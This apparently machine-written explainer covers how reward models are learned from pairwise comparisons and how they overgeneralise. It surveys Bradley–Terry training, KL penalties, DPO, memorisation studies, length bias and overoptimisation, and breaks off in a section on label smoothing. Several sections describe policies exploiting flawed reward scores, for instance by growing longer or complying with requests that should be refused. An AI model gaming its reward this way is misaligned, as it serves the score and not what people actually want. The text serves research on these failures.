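# Learning reward models from pairwise preferences without overgeneralising beyond the data

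## How a reward model is learned from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on comparisons, each made up of a prompt, a response that an annotator chose, and one that the annotator rejected. They then use the scores to train a language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it mainly for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a poem is good.

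A reward model can score any response a language model writes, but people will compare only a small fraction of those responses. Many scoring rules agree on all the recorded comparisons but disagree about the rest. Training selects one of these rules, which may reflect preferences that nobody holds. The best-known example is favouring long answers, which a reward model can learn from data in which the better answers also tended to be longer. Overgeneralisation here means extending preferences to new cases without support from the comparisons.

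### From choices to scores

In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons instead of example answers: someone who could never write a good answer can often still pick the better of two. Annotation forms differ. Anthropic's early annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to lean one way. The public leaderboard LMArena lets visitors answer that two responses are about the same. Nearly all developers then reduce these judgements to a record of which response won, which discards how much better it was and leaves no way to record a tie.

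Lambert's *Lecture 2* gives an example of a comparison in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The chosen answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected answer attributes the color to the way light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". The chosen answer is plainly more accurate, but it is also four words longer, and the record does not show which difference decided the choice.

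Scores require an assumption about how they relate to choices. Almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, survey its uses in sports analytics, psychometrics and social choice as well as in machine learning. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B is then

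P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Its input, A's score minus B's, is called the margin. A margin of 0 means even odds, a margin of 1 means A wins 73% of the time, and a margin of 2 means A wins 88% of the time.

Training adjusts the network so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For a chosen response c and a rejected response d, the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

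loss = −log σ(r(x, c) − r(x, d)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, with a larger adjustment the more probability the model still gives to the wrong outcome. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The reward model is usually a language model already trained to follow instructions, with one extra layer that outputs a single number at the end of the response. It therefore starts with the features of text it learned before training on comparisons.

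*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites many proofs that maximising the probability of the data recovers the true scores when choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Those proofs concern items that are compared with each other often, such as teams in a league, which is rarely true of responses to prompts.

### From scores to a policy

The policy is the language model that developers train against the reward model's scores. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Increasing n optimises harder for the reward model's score.

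Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, making high-scoring responses more likely step by step. Without some restraint, the policy can end up far from where it began. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how much more probable a response is under the new policy than under the old, averaged over responses drawn from the new policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook that goes with Lambert's course, explains it as how far one probability distribution has drifted from another, with zero meaning that they are identical. For best-of-n, the divergence can be calculated from n alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000.

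With a KL penalty, the policy π maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where π_ref is the policy before this stage of training and β sets the price of drifting. The best possible solution has a simple form: take each response's original probability, multiply it by e^(r(x, y)/β), and rescale so that everything sums to one. The value of β matters enormously. A response that leads another by a margin of 1 sees its relative odds rise about sevenfold when β is 0.5, and about 22,000-fold when β is 0.1.

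*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard justification for the penalty, which is that it keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty limits the damage from wrong scores but does not correct them. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the quality of the responses depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

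Some developers have since dropped the penalty. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, lists GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models among the 2026 systems trained without it. He says this is because much of today's reinforcement learning uses rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests, and these are much harder to exploit. That reason does not apply when the reward is learned.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the policy, so that r(x, y) equals β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels from the difference between their rewards. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons.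 The policy still implies a reward model, the one for which it would be the best policy. DPO therefore removes a stage of the procedure but relies on the same comparisons and the same assumption about choices, so anything the comparisons leave undetermined for a reward model is also undetermined for DPO.

### What the comparisons do not settle

Some of what comparisons leave undetermined is harmless. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt and 50 to the score of every response to another changes no margin between responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that any such addition, however it varies with the prompt, leaves the predicted choices and the best KL-penalised policy unchanged. Statisticians therefore fix the scores by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for instance, requires them to sum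 to zero. But a raw score has no meaning on its own. Lambert describes a selection method that pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones overall. This method relies on score differences between prompts, which same-prompt comparisons don't determine.

Sparse data are a more serious problem. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with the public arenas that rank language models. One arena ranked 130 models from 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. A reward model's training data typically contain each response only once, so N responses give N/2 comparisons, while estimating a separate score for each response would take at least on the order of N log N. Even perfect scores for those N responses would be of little use, since the policy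 will generate new responses.

Because responses share features, a reward model can learn about pairs that annotators never compared. If the score depends on features of the text, a comparison between two responses about the colour of the sky also helps to score a pair about tax law, as long as the pairs differ in similar ways. Sun and colleagues treat reward modelling as a regression on such features, and they prove that with enough comparisons the learned reward approaches the true one, up to a constant. The guarantee requires the true reward to be a smooth function of the features. It bounds the average error over pairs like those in the data, but does not cover combinations of features that the data lack. The comparisons constrain scores for new pairs only through shared features, so how well the model generalises depends on which features it uses.

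Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward function would leave the data unchanged, even with infinitely many comparisons. In their setting, an agent moves through a series of states and collects a reward at each step, and annotators compare stretches of its behaviour. If annotators never err, the data reveal only the order of the stretches, so doubling every reward would leave every choice the same. If annotators err in the Bradley–Terry manner, more often when two stretches are close in value, the frequency of errors also reveals how large the gaps are. Noisy annotators are therefore more informative than perfect ones. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times, and a real dataset of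 comparisons guarantees neither.

Their result on moving a reward function to a new environment is more directly relevant to language models. They write that when the states an agent can reach in use are very different from those in training, the learned reward "will mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm", meaning the assumptions by which a learner goes beyond its data. They prove that a much smaller change can do similar harm, at least when the reward for an action depends on the state it leads to. A reward model is in a similar position when the policy has learned to write responses unlike any in the comparisons.

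A purely numerical problem also arises when a scoring rule gets every comparison right. Doubling all its scores doubles every margin and lowers the loss, while every prediction stays correct. No best set of scores exists, because the loss approaches zero only as the scores grow without limit. Sun and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem, in which the estimated margin becomes unstable when one response nearly always wins, and they advise comparing responses of similar quality. Developers generally deal with the problem by stopping training. Lambert notes that they typically train a reward model for a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. The scores then depend partly on where training began and where it stopped.

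### One comparison, two features

A very small example shows all of this at once. Let the reward model use just two features:

Reward = w1 × accuracy + w2 × length.

Accuracy is a relevant feature because it determines how good a response is, while length is an incidental feature that goes along with quality in the data without determining it. The data consist of a single comparison, in which the winner is one unit more accurate and one unit longer.

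The margin is then w1 + w2, and the loss is −log σ(w1 + w2), which depends only on the sum of the weights. Weights of 5 and 0 give a margin of 5 and a loss of 0.007. Weights of 0 and 5, which ignore accuracy, give the same margin and loss, as do weights of 8 and −3, which reward brevity. If training starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly moves each in the direction that lowers the loss, both rise by the same amount at every step and never stop rising.

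The textbook cure is a prior, a statement of which weights are plausible before any data arrive. Take a standard normal prior for each weight, a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In the loss this appears as a penalty of half the square of each weight:

−log σ(w1 + w2) + w1²/2 + w2²/2.

There is now a single best answer. The two weights enter the expression in the same way, so they must be equal, and setting the slope to zero gives w = σ(−2w), so w is about 0.34. The margin is then about 0.67, and the model assigns a 66% probability to the annotator's choice, which is suitably modest for a single observation.

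Yet the model gives length exactly as much weight as accuracy. If two responses are equally accurate and one is a unit longer, the model predicts that 58% of annotators would choose the longer one, although no annotator has ever expressed such a preference. If one response is one unit more accurate but two units shorter than the other, its margin is 0.34 − 2 × 0.34 = −0.34, so the model scores the longer, less accurate response higher.

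The even split comes from the prior. If the designer rules out any weight on length, accuracy gets a weight of 0.40 and length gets zero. If the designer keeps the normal prior but measures length in units half as large, so that the winner is now two units longer, the weights become 0.24 for accuracy and 0.47 for length, and length supplies four-fifths of the margin. The annotator and the two responses are the same in each case. Any division of the credit comes from the learner's assumptions and not from the data, because accuracy and length always vary together in the data. A neural network also divides the credit according to its assumptions, but these are harder to write down because they lie in the features it learned beforehand, its starting weights and how long it was trained.

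### Ignorance, noise and disagreement

Asking more people about the same pair can determine the size of the margin, but not how it is divided between the two weights. Suppose that 100 annotators judge the pair and 73 choose the longer, more accurate response. Because the annotators disagree, the loss now has a finite minimum even without a prior, with w1 + w2 at log(73/27), or about 1. This fixes the margin, as Skalse and colleagues' result would suggest. But weights of 1 and 0 fit the 100 judgements exactly as well as weights of 0 and 1.

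One source of uncertainty is the 27 dissenting choices, which reflect noise or real disagreement. A thousand more annotators would measure their share more precisely but would not eliminate it. Uncertainty about the split between length and accuracy is epistemic, meaning that it comes from too little data. It would shrink with new pairs in which the longer response was not also the more accurate one, but not with more labels on the old pair.

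The Bradley–Terry formula does not distinguish noise from disagreement. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that each response has one true value, which each annotator judges with a fixed personal bias. Under that assumption, every annotator would answer the same way if asked again, and the 27 reflect different tastes. They point out that the same formula also follows if each choice is partly random, in which case the 27 are slips. Someone who wants to respect a minority's taste for short answers needs to know which explanation is right. Lambert considers it an open question in the field whether disagreement is noise or signal.

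A reward model's output mixes all of these together. In the example, the model predicts that 58% of people would choose the longer of two equally accurate responses, although no one was surveyed. The prediction looks the same as a summary of a survey in which 58 out of 100 people chose the longer response.

### Where optimisation leads

This matters mainly because the policy also produces responses unlike those in the comparisons. Optimisation searches for high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which the score equals real quality plus independent random error. If quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores 2 above the mean has an expected quality only 1 above the mean. This is disappointing but not dangerous, because quality still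 rises with the score.

Their experiments gave a worse result. Quality rose at first, then fell as the policy continued to optimise the score, which they call overoptimisation. They attribute the fall mainly to the policy leaving the range of the training data. In their example, if longer answers are always better within the training data, the reward model may score longer answers higher at every length, including lengths where longer answers are no longer better.

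In the worked example, a policy can keep raising its score by making responses longer, but it can gain nothing more from accuracy once a response is fully correct. A policy with one unit of accuracy left to gain can add 0.34 to its score, whereas ten extra units of length add 3.4, even though the only comparison in the data involved a difference of one unit. The KL penalty slows the drift towards longer responses but doesn't reverse it. With β at 0.1, the best penalised policy multiplies a response's relative odds by almost 30 for each additional unit of length. Best-of-n sampling also favours length, because as n grows, the candidates are more likely to include an extremely long response, which the reward model will score highest.

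How far a policy can safely go depends on how much the comparisons covered. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, put a limit on it. They imagine a large stock of possible responses whose qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. There are M comparisons, any given prompt makes a fraction p of the responses suitable, and the policy may move a KL distance of at most K. The average gain in quality over the starting policy then cannot exceed

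s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The term in M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and, in this model, carry no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than the best suitable response among those 2M. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows, so the useful KL distance grows with the logarithm of M. Doubling the number of comparisons allows about 0.7 more units of KL distance, and moving beyond that risks overoptimisation.

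Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. They raised n in best-of-n to as high as 8,192 and recorded the peak in quality. With noiseless labels, the square root of log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in that peak, although for the smallest reward model log M itself accounted for about as much.

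The idealised learner in this theory gives all responses outside the comparisons the average score, so training does not push the policy towards them. A real reward model scores these responses based on the features they share with the compared ones. If one of those features is length, the responses furthest from the data can also get the highest scores.

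## What reward models infer that their data do not support

Developers can look for unsupported preferences in a reward model by comparing how it judges a pair of responses when its training data included that pair and when they did not. This is useful because such preferences can't be read directly from the model's weights. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) made this comparison for almost 195,000 pairs and found that its reward models relied most on simple rules, such as "longer is better", when judging pairs from outside the training data.

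### Measuring memorisation

The measure they used is counterfactual memorisation, which Vitaly Feldman introduced in 2020. It requires training many reward models on different subsets of the same data. For each pair,

counterfactual memorisation = (average probability of the annotator's choice, from models trained with the pair) − (average probability of the annotator's choice, from models trained without it).

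A value near 1 means the models get the pair right only if they have trained on it. A value near 0 means training on the pair makes no difference, either because the other comparisons are enough to predict it or because the models get it wrong whether or not they trained on it. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore also report the two averages separately.

Pairs that break a learned rule have higher counterfactual memorisation than pairs that follow it, as the worked example illustrates. After training on the example's one comparison, the model gave accuracy and length a weight of 0.34 each. Suppose that an annotator judges a second pair and chooses a response that is one unit more accurate but two units shorter. The model gives that choice a probability of 42%. If the second pair is added to the training data, with the same prior, the weights become 0.65 for accuracy and −0.16 for length, and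 the probability rises to 73%, so the pair's counterfactual memorisation is 0.31. If the second pair had instead repeated the first, the probability would have risen from 66% to 74%, a difference of 0.08.

A high score is not necessarily a fault, since the second pair corrected how the model treated length. A model with two weights has to change its rule to fit an exception, but a network with a billion parameters can fit the exception and still apply the old rule to everything else.

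Verhoeven and colleagues used two datasets. PRISM has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people in 38 countries, who rated responses from 1 to 100. The opening responses in each conversation came from a pool of 21 language models. The part of the Community dataset they used has 137,000 pairs from about 770 English-speaking users in India and the United States, who picked the best of four responses by a single language model. For each dataset, they drew 25 random subsets, with every pair appearing in 20 of them, and trained a reward model on each subset. Each subset contained either all of a person's choices or none, so no reward model could learn someone's tastes from some of their choices and apply them to the rest.

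They then looked for properties of the pairs that would predict the results. They labelled each response with 84 features, covering its length, tone and politeness and whether it refused the request, and added the datasets' records about users and language models. They used a small neural network to predict the reward models' performance on each pair from these features, and Shapley values, a standard method, to divide each prediction among them. The features accounted for 52% of the variation in held-out performance on PRISM and 38% on Community.

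### What the reward models had learned

Most pairs were easy, and the reward models predicted them well with or without training on them. Much of the improvement from training was on pairs where the annotator's preference was strong. In PRISM, performance on trained pairs rose steadily with the gap between the annotator's two ratings, while performance on held-out pairs hardly changed except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because they would like a reward model to handle obvious cases with general rules and memorise only close or controversial ones. The Bradley–Terry loss discourages this, since it keeps falling as the margins on correctly ranked pairs widen.

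The training method may explain part of this pattern in PRISM. The loss included an extra term that required a wider margin where the ratings were further apart, which would by itself make trained pairs with strong preferences stand out. The Community experiment is better evidence because it had no such term, and the strength of preference mattered even more. However, Verhoeven and colleagues had to estimate the strength of preference in that experiment from cases in which several people answered the same prompt.

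In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each response. The reward models were not given this information and could only infer it from style, yet their ranking of the 21 language models agreed closely with the annotators' (rank correlation 0.81 to 0.85). Recognising the language model is therefore a good shortcut within PRISM, but it helps little when comparing two responses from the same one. It also fails when a generally unpopular language model gives the better answer, and the reward models did badly on such pairs unless they had trained on them.

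All the responses in Community came from one language model, so the reward models could not use this shortcut. They did much worse on held-out choices by people with no more than a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these people did not differ from other users in their command of English or the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models had memorised an artefact of how the dataset was assembled. Alternatively, this group, about a seventh of the users, may have tastes that the majority's choices do not predict. The data can't separate the two explanations because education and recruitment wave coincide almost completely.

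The clearest evidence of overgeneralisation comes from features that influence performance more on held-out pairs than on trained ones. In PRISM, length and complexity together had an average influence of 0.36 on held-out performance and 0.15 on trained performance. The reward models could predict the choice without having trained on the pair when the longer and more complex response had won, but often needed to have trained on it when the shorter one had won. A separate analysis of the reward models' starting network, which searched for features without using the 84 labels, gave a similar result. In the pairs with the highest memorisation, the annotator had chosen a brief response, sometimes a single word.

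The reward models also readily predicted that people would prefer complying with a request over refusing it, but they had to memorise the cases in which people preferred the refusal. Such a reward model could push a policy towards complying with requests it should refuse.

The three measures of sycophancy did not fit the pattern and had little effect overall. One of them, accepting the user's framing without question, was associated with high memorisation, but only because the reward models failed to predict held-out choices in which the preferred response accepted the framing and the other did not. This suggests that the models underestimated how much people like having their framing accepted.

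The study has several limits. The reward models started from a language model with 1 billion parameters, and training adjusted only added weights equal to 2% of the total. A check with 3 billion parameters and fewer subsets gave strongly correlated results, but Verhoeven and colleagues do not extend their conclusions beyond 10 billion. They also trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on new pairs was best after one (65% against 63% on PRISM, and 72% against 69% on Community), so their figures probably overstate how much an ordinary reward model memorises. Each held-out average is noisy because it covers only five reward models. Finally, the results are associations, because nobody lengthened a response while keeping everything else the same. Some of the influence of length may therefore come from other things that longer responses contain.

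### The record on length

Researchers had noticed the preference for length well before this. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), a reward model trained on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless responses scored 4,000 language model outputs, and its scores rose strongly with length. This correlation is weak evidence that the model preferred length itself, since the longer outputs may have been better.

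In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in three settings that reinforcement learning raised the reward mainly by making responses longer. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. After trying a range of countermeasures, they concluded that the reward models were the main source of this reliance on length. The length-only experiment shows that a reward model's other preferences may contribute little to the result. It also casts some doubt on how people measure improvement, because an evaluation that favoured length would produce the same finding.

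*One Bias After Another* (2026) still finds rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score in open reward models, even though their developers had trained them to have no length bias. The right figure is probably not zero, however, because people often do prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and sometimes ask for them (*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, 2025). A correlation therefore cannot show how much of a reward model's preference for length is justified. Verhoeven and colleagues' results are more informative on this point because they identify pairs on which the annotator chose the shorter response and the reward model would have chosen the longer one.

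### How quality falls under optimisation

Researchers measuring the damage from overoptimisation have to assess response quality repeatedly as the policy changes, which is very expensive with human judges. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response with the higher score as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy while recording the gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation.

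Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ for each method and reward model. Roughly, α determines the initial gain and β the loss that later outweighs it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watched only that score could not tell that the peak had passed.

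Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it held when they tested it on up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxies gave better results, mainly because β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but the effect did not follow as simple a formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not help. Policy size had a surprisingly small effect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

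Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain in quality. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too tight or too loose for the other. When they compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the quality curves were much more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked slightly higher.

The setup leaves out one source of error, the difference between what annotators choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may resemble one another. The gold and proxy models share an architecture, so they could share mistakes that people would notice, in which case the experiment would understate the problem.

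Later work has found similar behaviour without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula fitted well, although a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length when going beyond their data.

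Aouad and colleagues ran the most recent repetition, using a 70-billion-parameter judge more than ten times the size of Gao and colleagues' gold model. They added realistic noise that changed a third of the labels, and the peak in quality still grew with the number of comparisons much as their theory predicts. An idealised form of reinforcement learning gave the same result as best-of-n. Their formula describes the height of the peak but not how fast quality falls after it. Overoptimisation has thus been reproduced over four years, with several training methods and much larger models, but the judge in all three of these studies was a model. Aouad and colleagues list a test with human preferences as future work.

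### The same comparisons, different reward models

If comparisons only partly determine a reward model's preferences, two reward models should be able to fit the same data equally well and still disagree about new responses. Researchers can test this by comparing the reward model implied by a DPO policy with an explicit one.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit reward models and DPO-implied ones on the same comparisons, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the same dataset, the two kinds were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90%, and the DPO-implied models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most. The difference also affected policies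 trained for two further rounds of DPO on fresh responses labelled by each kind of reward model. Their win rate against GPT-4 was 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and 11.1% with the implied model's.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a DPO-implied reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. This refutes one proposed explanation, that DPO has a harder job because its model must learn to do both. They prove that the model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of δ while its probability of writing a correct response grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β), so a probability that starts out negligible can stay negligible. They confirmed this with a puzzle about finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The DPO-implied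 model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, but never produced a correct route itself.

Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how each model computes its score. An explicit reward model computes it from the network's internal representation of the whole response, and responses with the same meaning tend to have similar representations. A DPO-implied model adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), so training that raises the score of one response may leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. In tests with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the explicit models usually did better on paraphrased or translated responses. The DPO-implied models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both.

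This narrows Lin and colleagues' conclusion and only partly agrees with it. In one of their tests, reward models trained on summaries of Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles, and the DPO-implied model did worse there too. In any case, the two kinds of reward model share their comparisons, loss function and starting language model, so any difference in how they rank new responses must come from the learner.

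However, an incidental feature in the data does not always make a model less accurate. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted such features in training data. In one dataset, the correct answers contained an irrelevant date and the incorrect answers did not. The pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training examples. They trained 162 models using DPO, a related method called KTO, and ordinary training on example answers. Accuracy often fell when the pattern became more common, but in some arithmetic tasks it stayed level or rose. On questions about a document, DPO and KTO reached about 30% to 34% accuracy in some settings where training on example answers reached 40% to 48%. In arithmetic, DPO and KTO were more accurate than training on example answers. The study tested policies rather than separate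 reward models, but its results suggest that the harm from an incidental feature depends heavily on the task.

### Why held-out accuracy can hide the fault

The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on held-out comparisons, the share in which it scores the chosen response higher. This check is weaker when the held-out comparisons come from the same source as the training data, because incidental features correlate with quality there too. The weights from the worked example illustrate this. In both columns of the table, the better response is one unit more accurate.

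| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Margin if the better response is one unit longer | Margin if the better response is two units shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | −10 |
| 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.67 | −0.34 |
| 8 | −3 | 5 | 14 |

All four reward models are 100% accurate if every held-out pair resembles the training pair. Two of them prefer a longer response to a more accurate one, but this can be detected only with pairs in which the longer response is less accurate.

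*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes four kinds of test by whether the prompts are new and whether the responses come from new language models. It calls a reward model overoptimised when its accuracy keeps rising on familiar prompts with familiar language models but falls on the other kinds of test. Even Verhoeven and colleagues' held-out pairs were a lenient test by this standard, because the people were new but the language models were not. Recognising the popular language models therefore still helped a reward model. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users, or all the responses by certain language models.

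Public benchmarks have a similar problem. *RewardBench* (2024), the most widely used, tests whether reward models can pick the better of two responses. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which were unpublished requests that people had typed to chatbots. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it, which Verhoeven and colleagues cite as evidence that memorised shortcuts inflate benchmark scores.

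The fall is weaker evidence than it looks because RewardBench 2 changed more than the prompts. It also covers harder subjects, and for most prompts the model must pick the best of four responses, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. A reward model that ranks the right answer above any one wrong answer 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time, if its errors were independent. The new format could therefore account for most of a 20-point fall. Malik and colleagues removed prompts that overlapped with tests of language models, but the remaining prompts may still resemble reward models' training data.

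Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed more closely for reward models they had trained themselves than for other developers' models. They take this as a possible sign that the other developers had fitted their models to the old benchmark.

A reward model's benchmark score also predicts the results of best-of-16 sampling better than those of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 sampling with 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between the results and RewardBench 2 scores. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Apart from the weakest, the reward models that matched the policy gave about equally good results, although their benchmark scores ranged from 50 to 68. Quality dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different language models, or when the reward model had trained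 on different prompts, even if its benchmark score was high. Best-of-16 moves the policy by a KL divergence of only about 1.8, so the reward model mostly judges ordinary responses. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, which may be why the benchmark predicts its results less well.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also reports only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it, and finds that reward models of similar accuracy can produce quite different policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) finds that, among the top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlate negatively with the results of RLHF. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites such results as evidence that accuracy alone may not show how good a reward model is.

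A reward model can do well on a benchmark and still lead to a bad policy, partly because accuracy doesn't measure how large the errors are. The model may rank 99 pairs in 100 correctly but give an extremely high score to one kind of bad response, and optimisation will then steer the policy towards that kind of response.

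## The view that learned values should be updated gradually and held as probabilities

One comparison is weak evidence about what people want, but without some restraint, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss can drive the margin between two responses towards infinity after a single recorded choice. Supporters of gradual updating want each comparison to move the learned scores only as far as the evidence warrants. Some limit how closely a reward model can fit its data. Others keep a posterior, a probability distribution over possible reward functions given the comparisons so far, which narrows as more comparisons arrive.

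### Responses that annotators compare only once

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a simple example of how a reward model can overfit a single comparison. Three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times, which is enough to estimate the difference in their scores to within about 0.07. They compare the first with the third only once, and the third has a 27% chance of winning. Whichever wins, the loss is lowest when the winner's lead is infinite. So in 27% of cases, a fully trained reward model ranks a response with a true score of 0 above the others, and a policy trained on it without a KL penalty learns to produce only that response.

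A large dataset does not remove the problem if some responses remain rare, as nearly all do in reward modelling. Zhu and colleagues show that for any number of comparisons above 500, there is a three-response case in which full training has at least a 9% chance of producing an arbitrarily large loss on new comparisons.

Their analysis also suggests why a single pass through the data works fairly well. If all scores start equal, the first training step moves each response's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. The score of a response that has won hundreds of times can therefore move much further than the score of a response with one comparison.

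DPO is more exposed to this problem, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If every recorded choice between two responses favours the same one, the best DPO policy gives the other a probability of zero, however large β, the weight on the KL penalty for drifting from the original policy. Such unanimity can easily happen by chance. When 80% of people prefer a response, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think that explicit reward models avoid the problem because developers regularise them and leave them underfitted. Their scores stay finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect, whereas DPO has no separate reward model to underfit.

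### Limiting the fit

The prior in the worked example is already a limit of this kind, since it penalises large weights. Softening the labels is another. Instead of recording that the chosen response won, label smoothing records that it won with probability 1 − ε. Writing m for the margin, the loss becomes

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m) = −log σ(m) + ε × m.

The right-hand side is the ordinary loss plus a penalty of ε for each unit of margin. When ε is 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2 and rises as the margin grows further. *GRAM* (2025) tried label smoothing on a generative reward model, which is a language model that judges responses by generating text. Ordinary smoothing raised accuracy from 68.4% to 69.1% on one test and from 82.1% to 82.5% on another. A modified version reached 70.6% and 83.6%.

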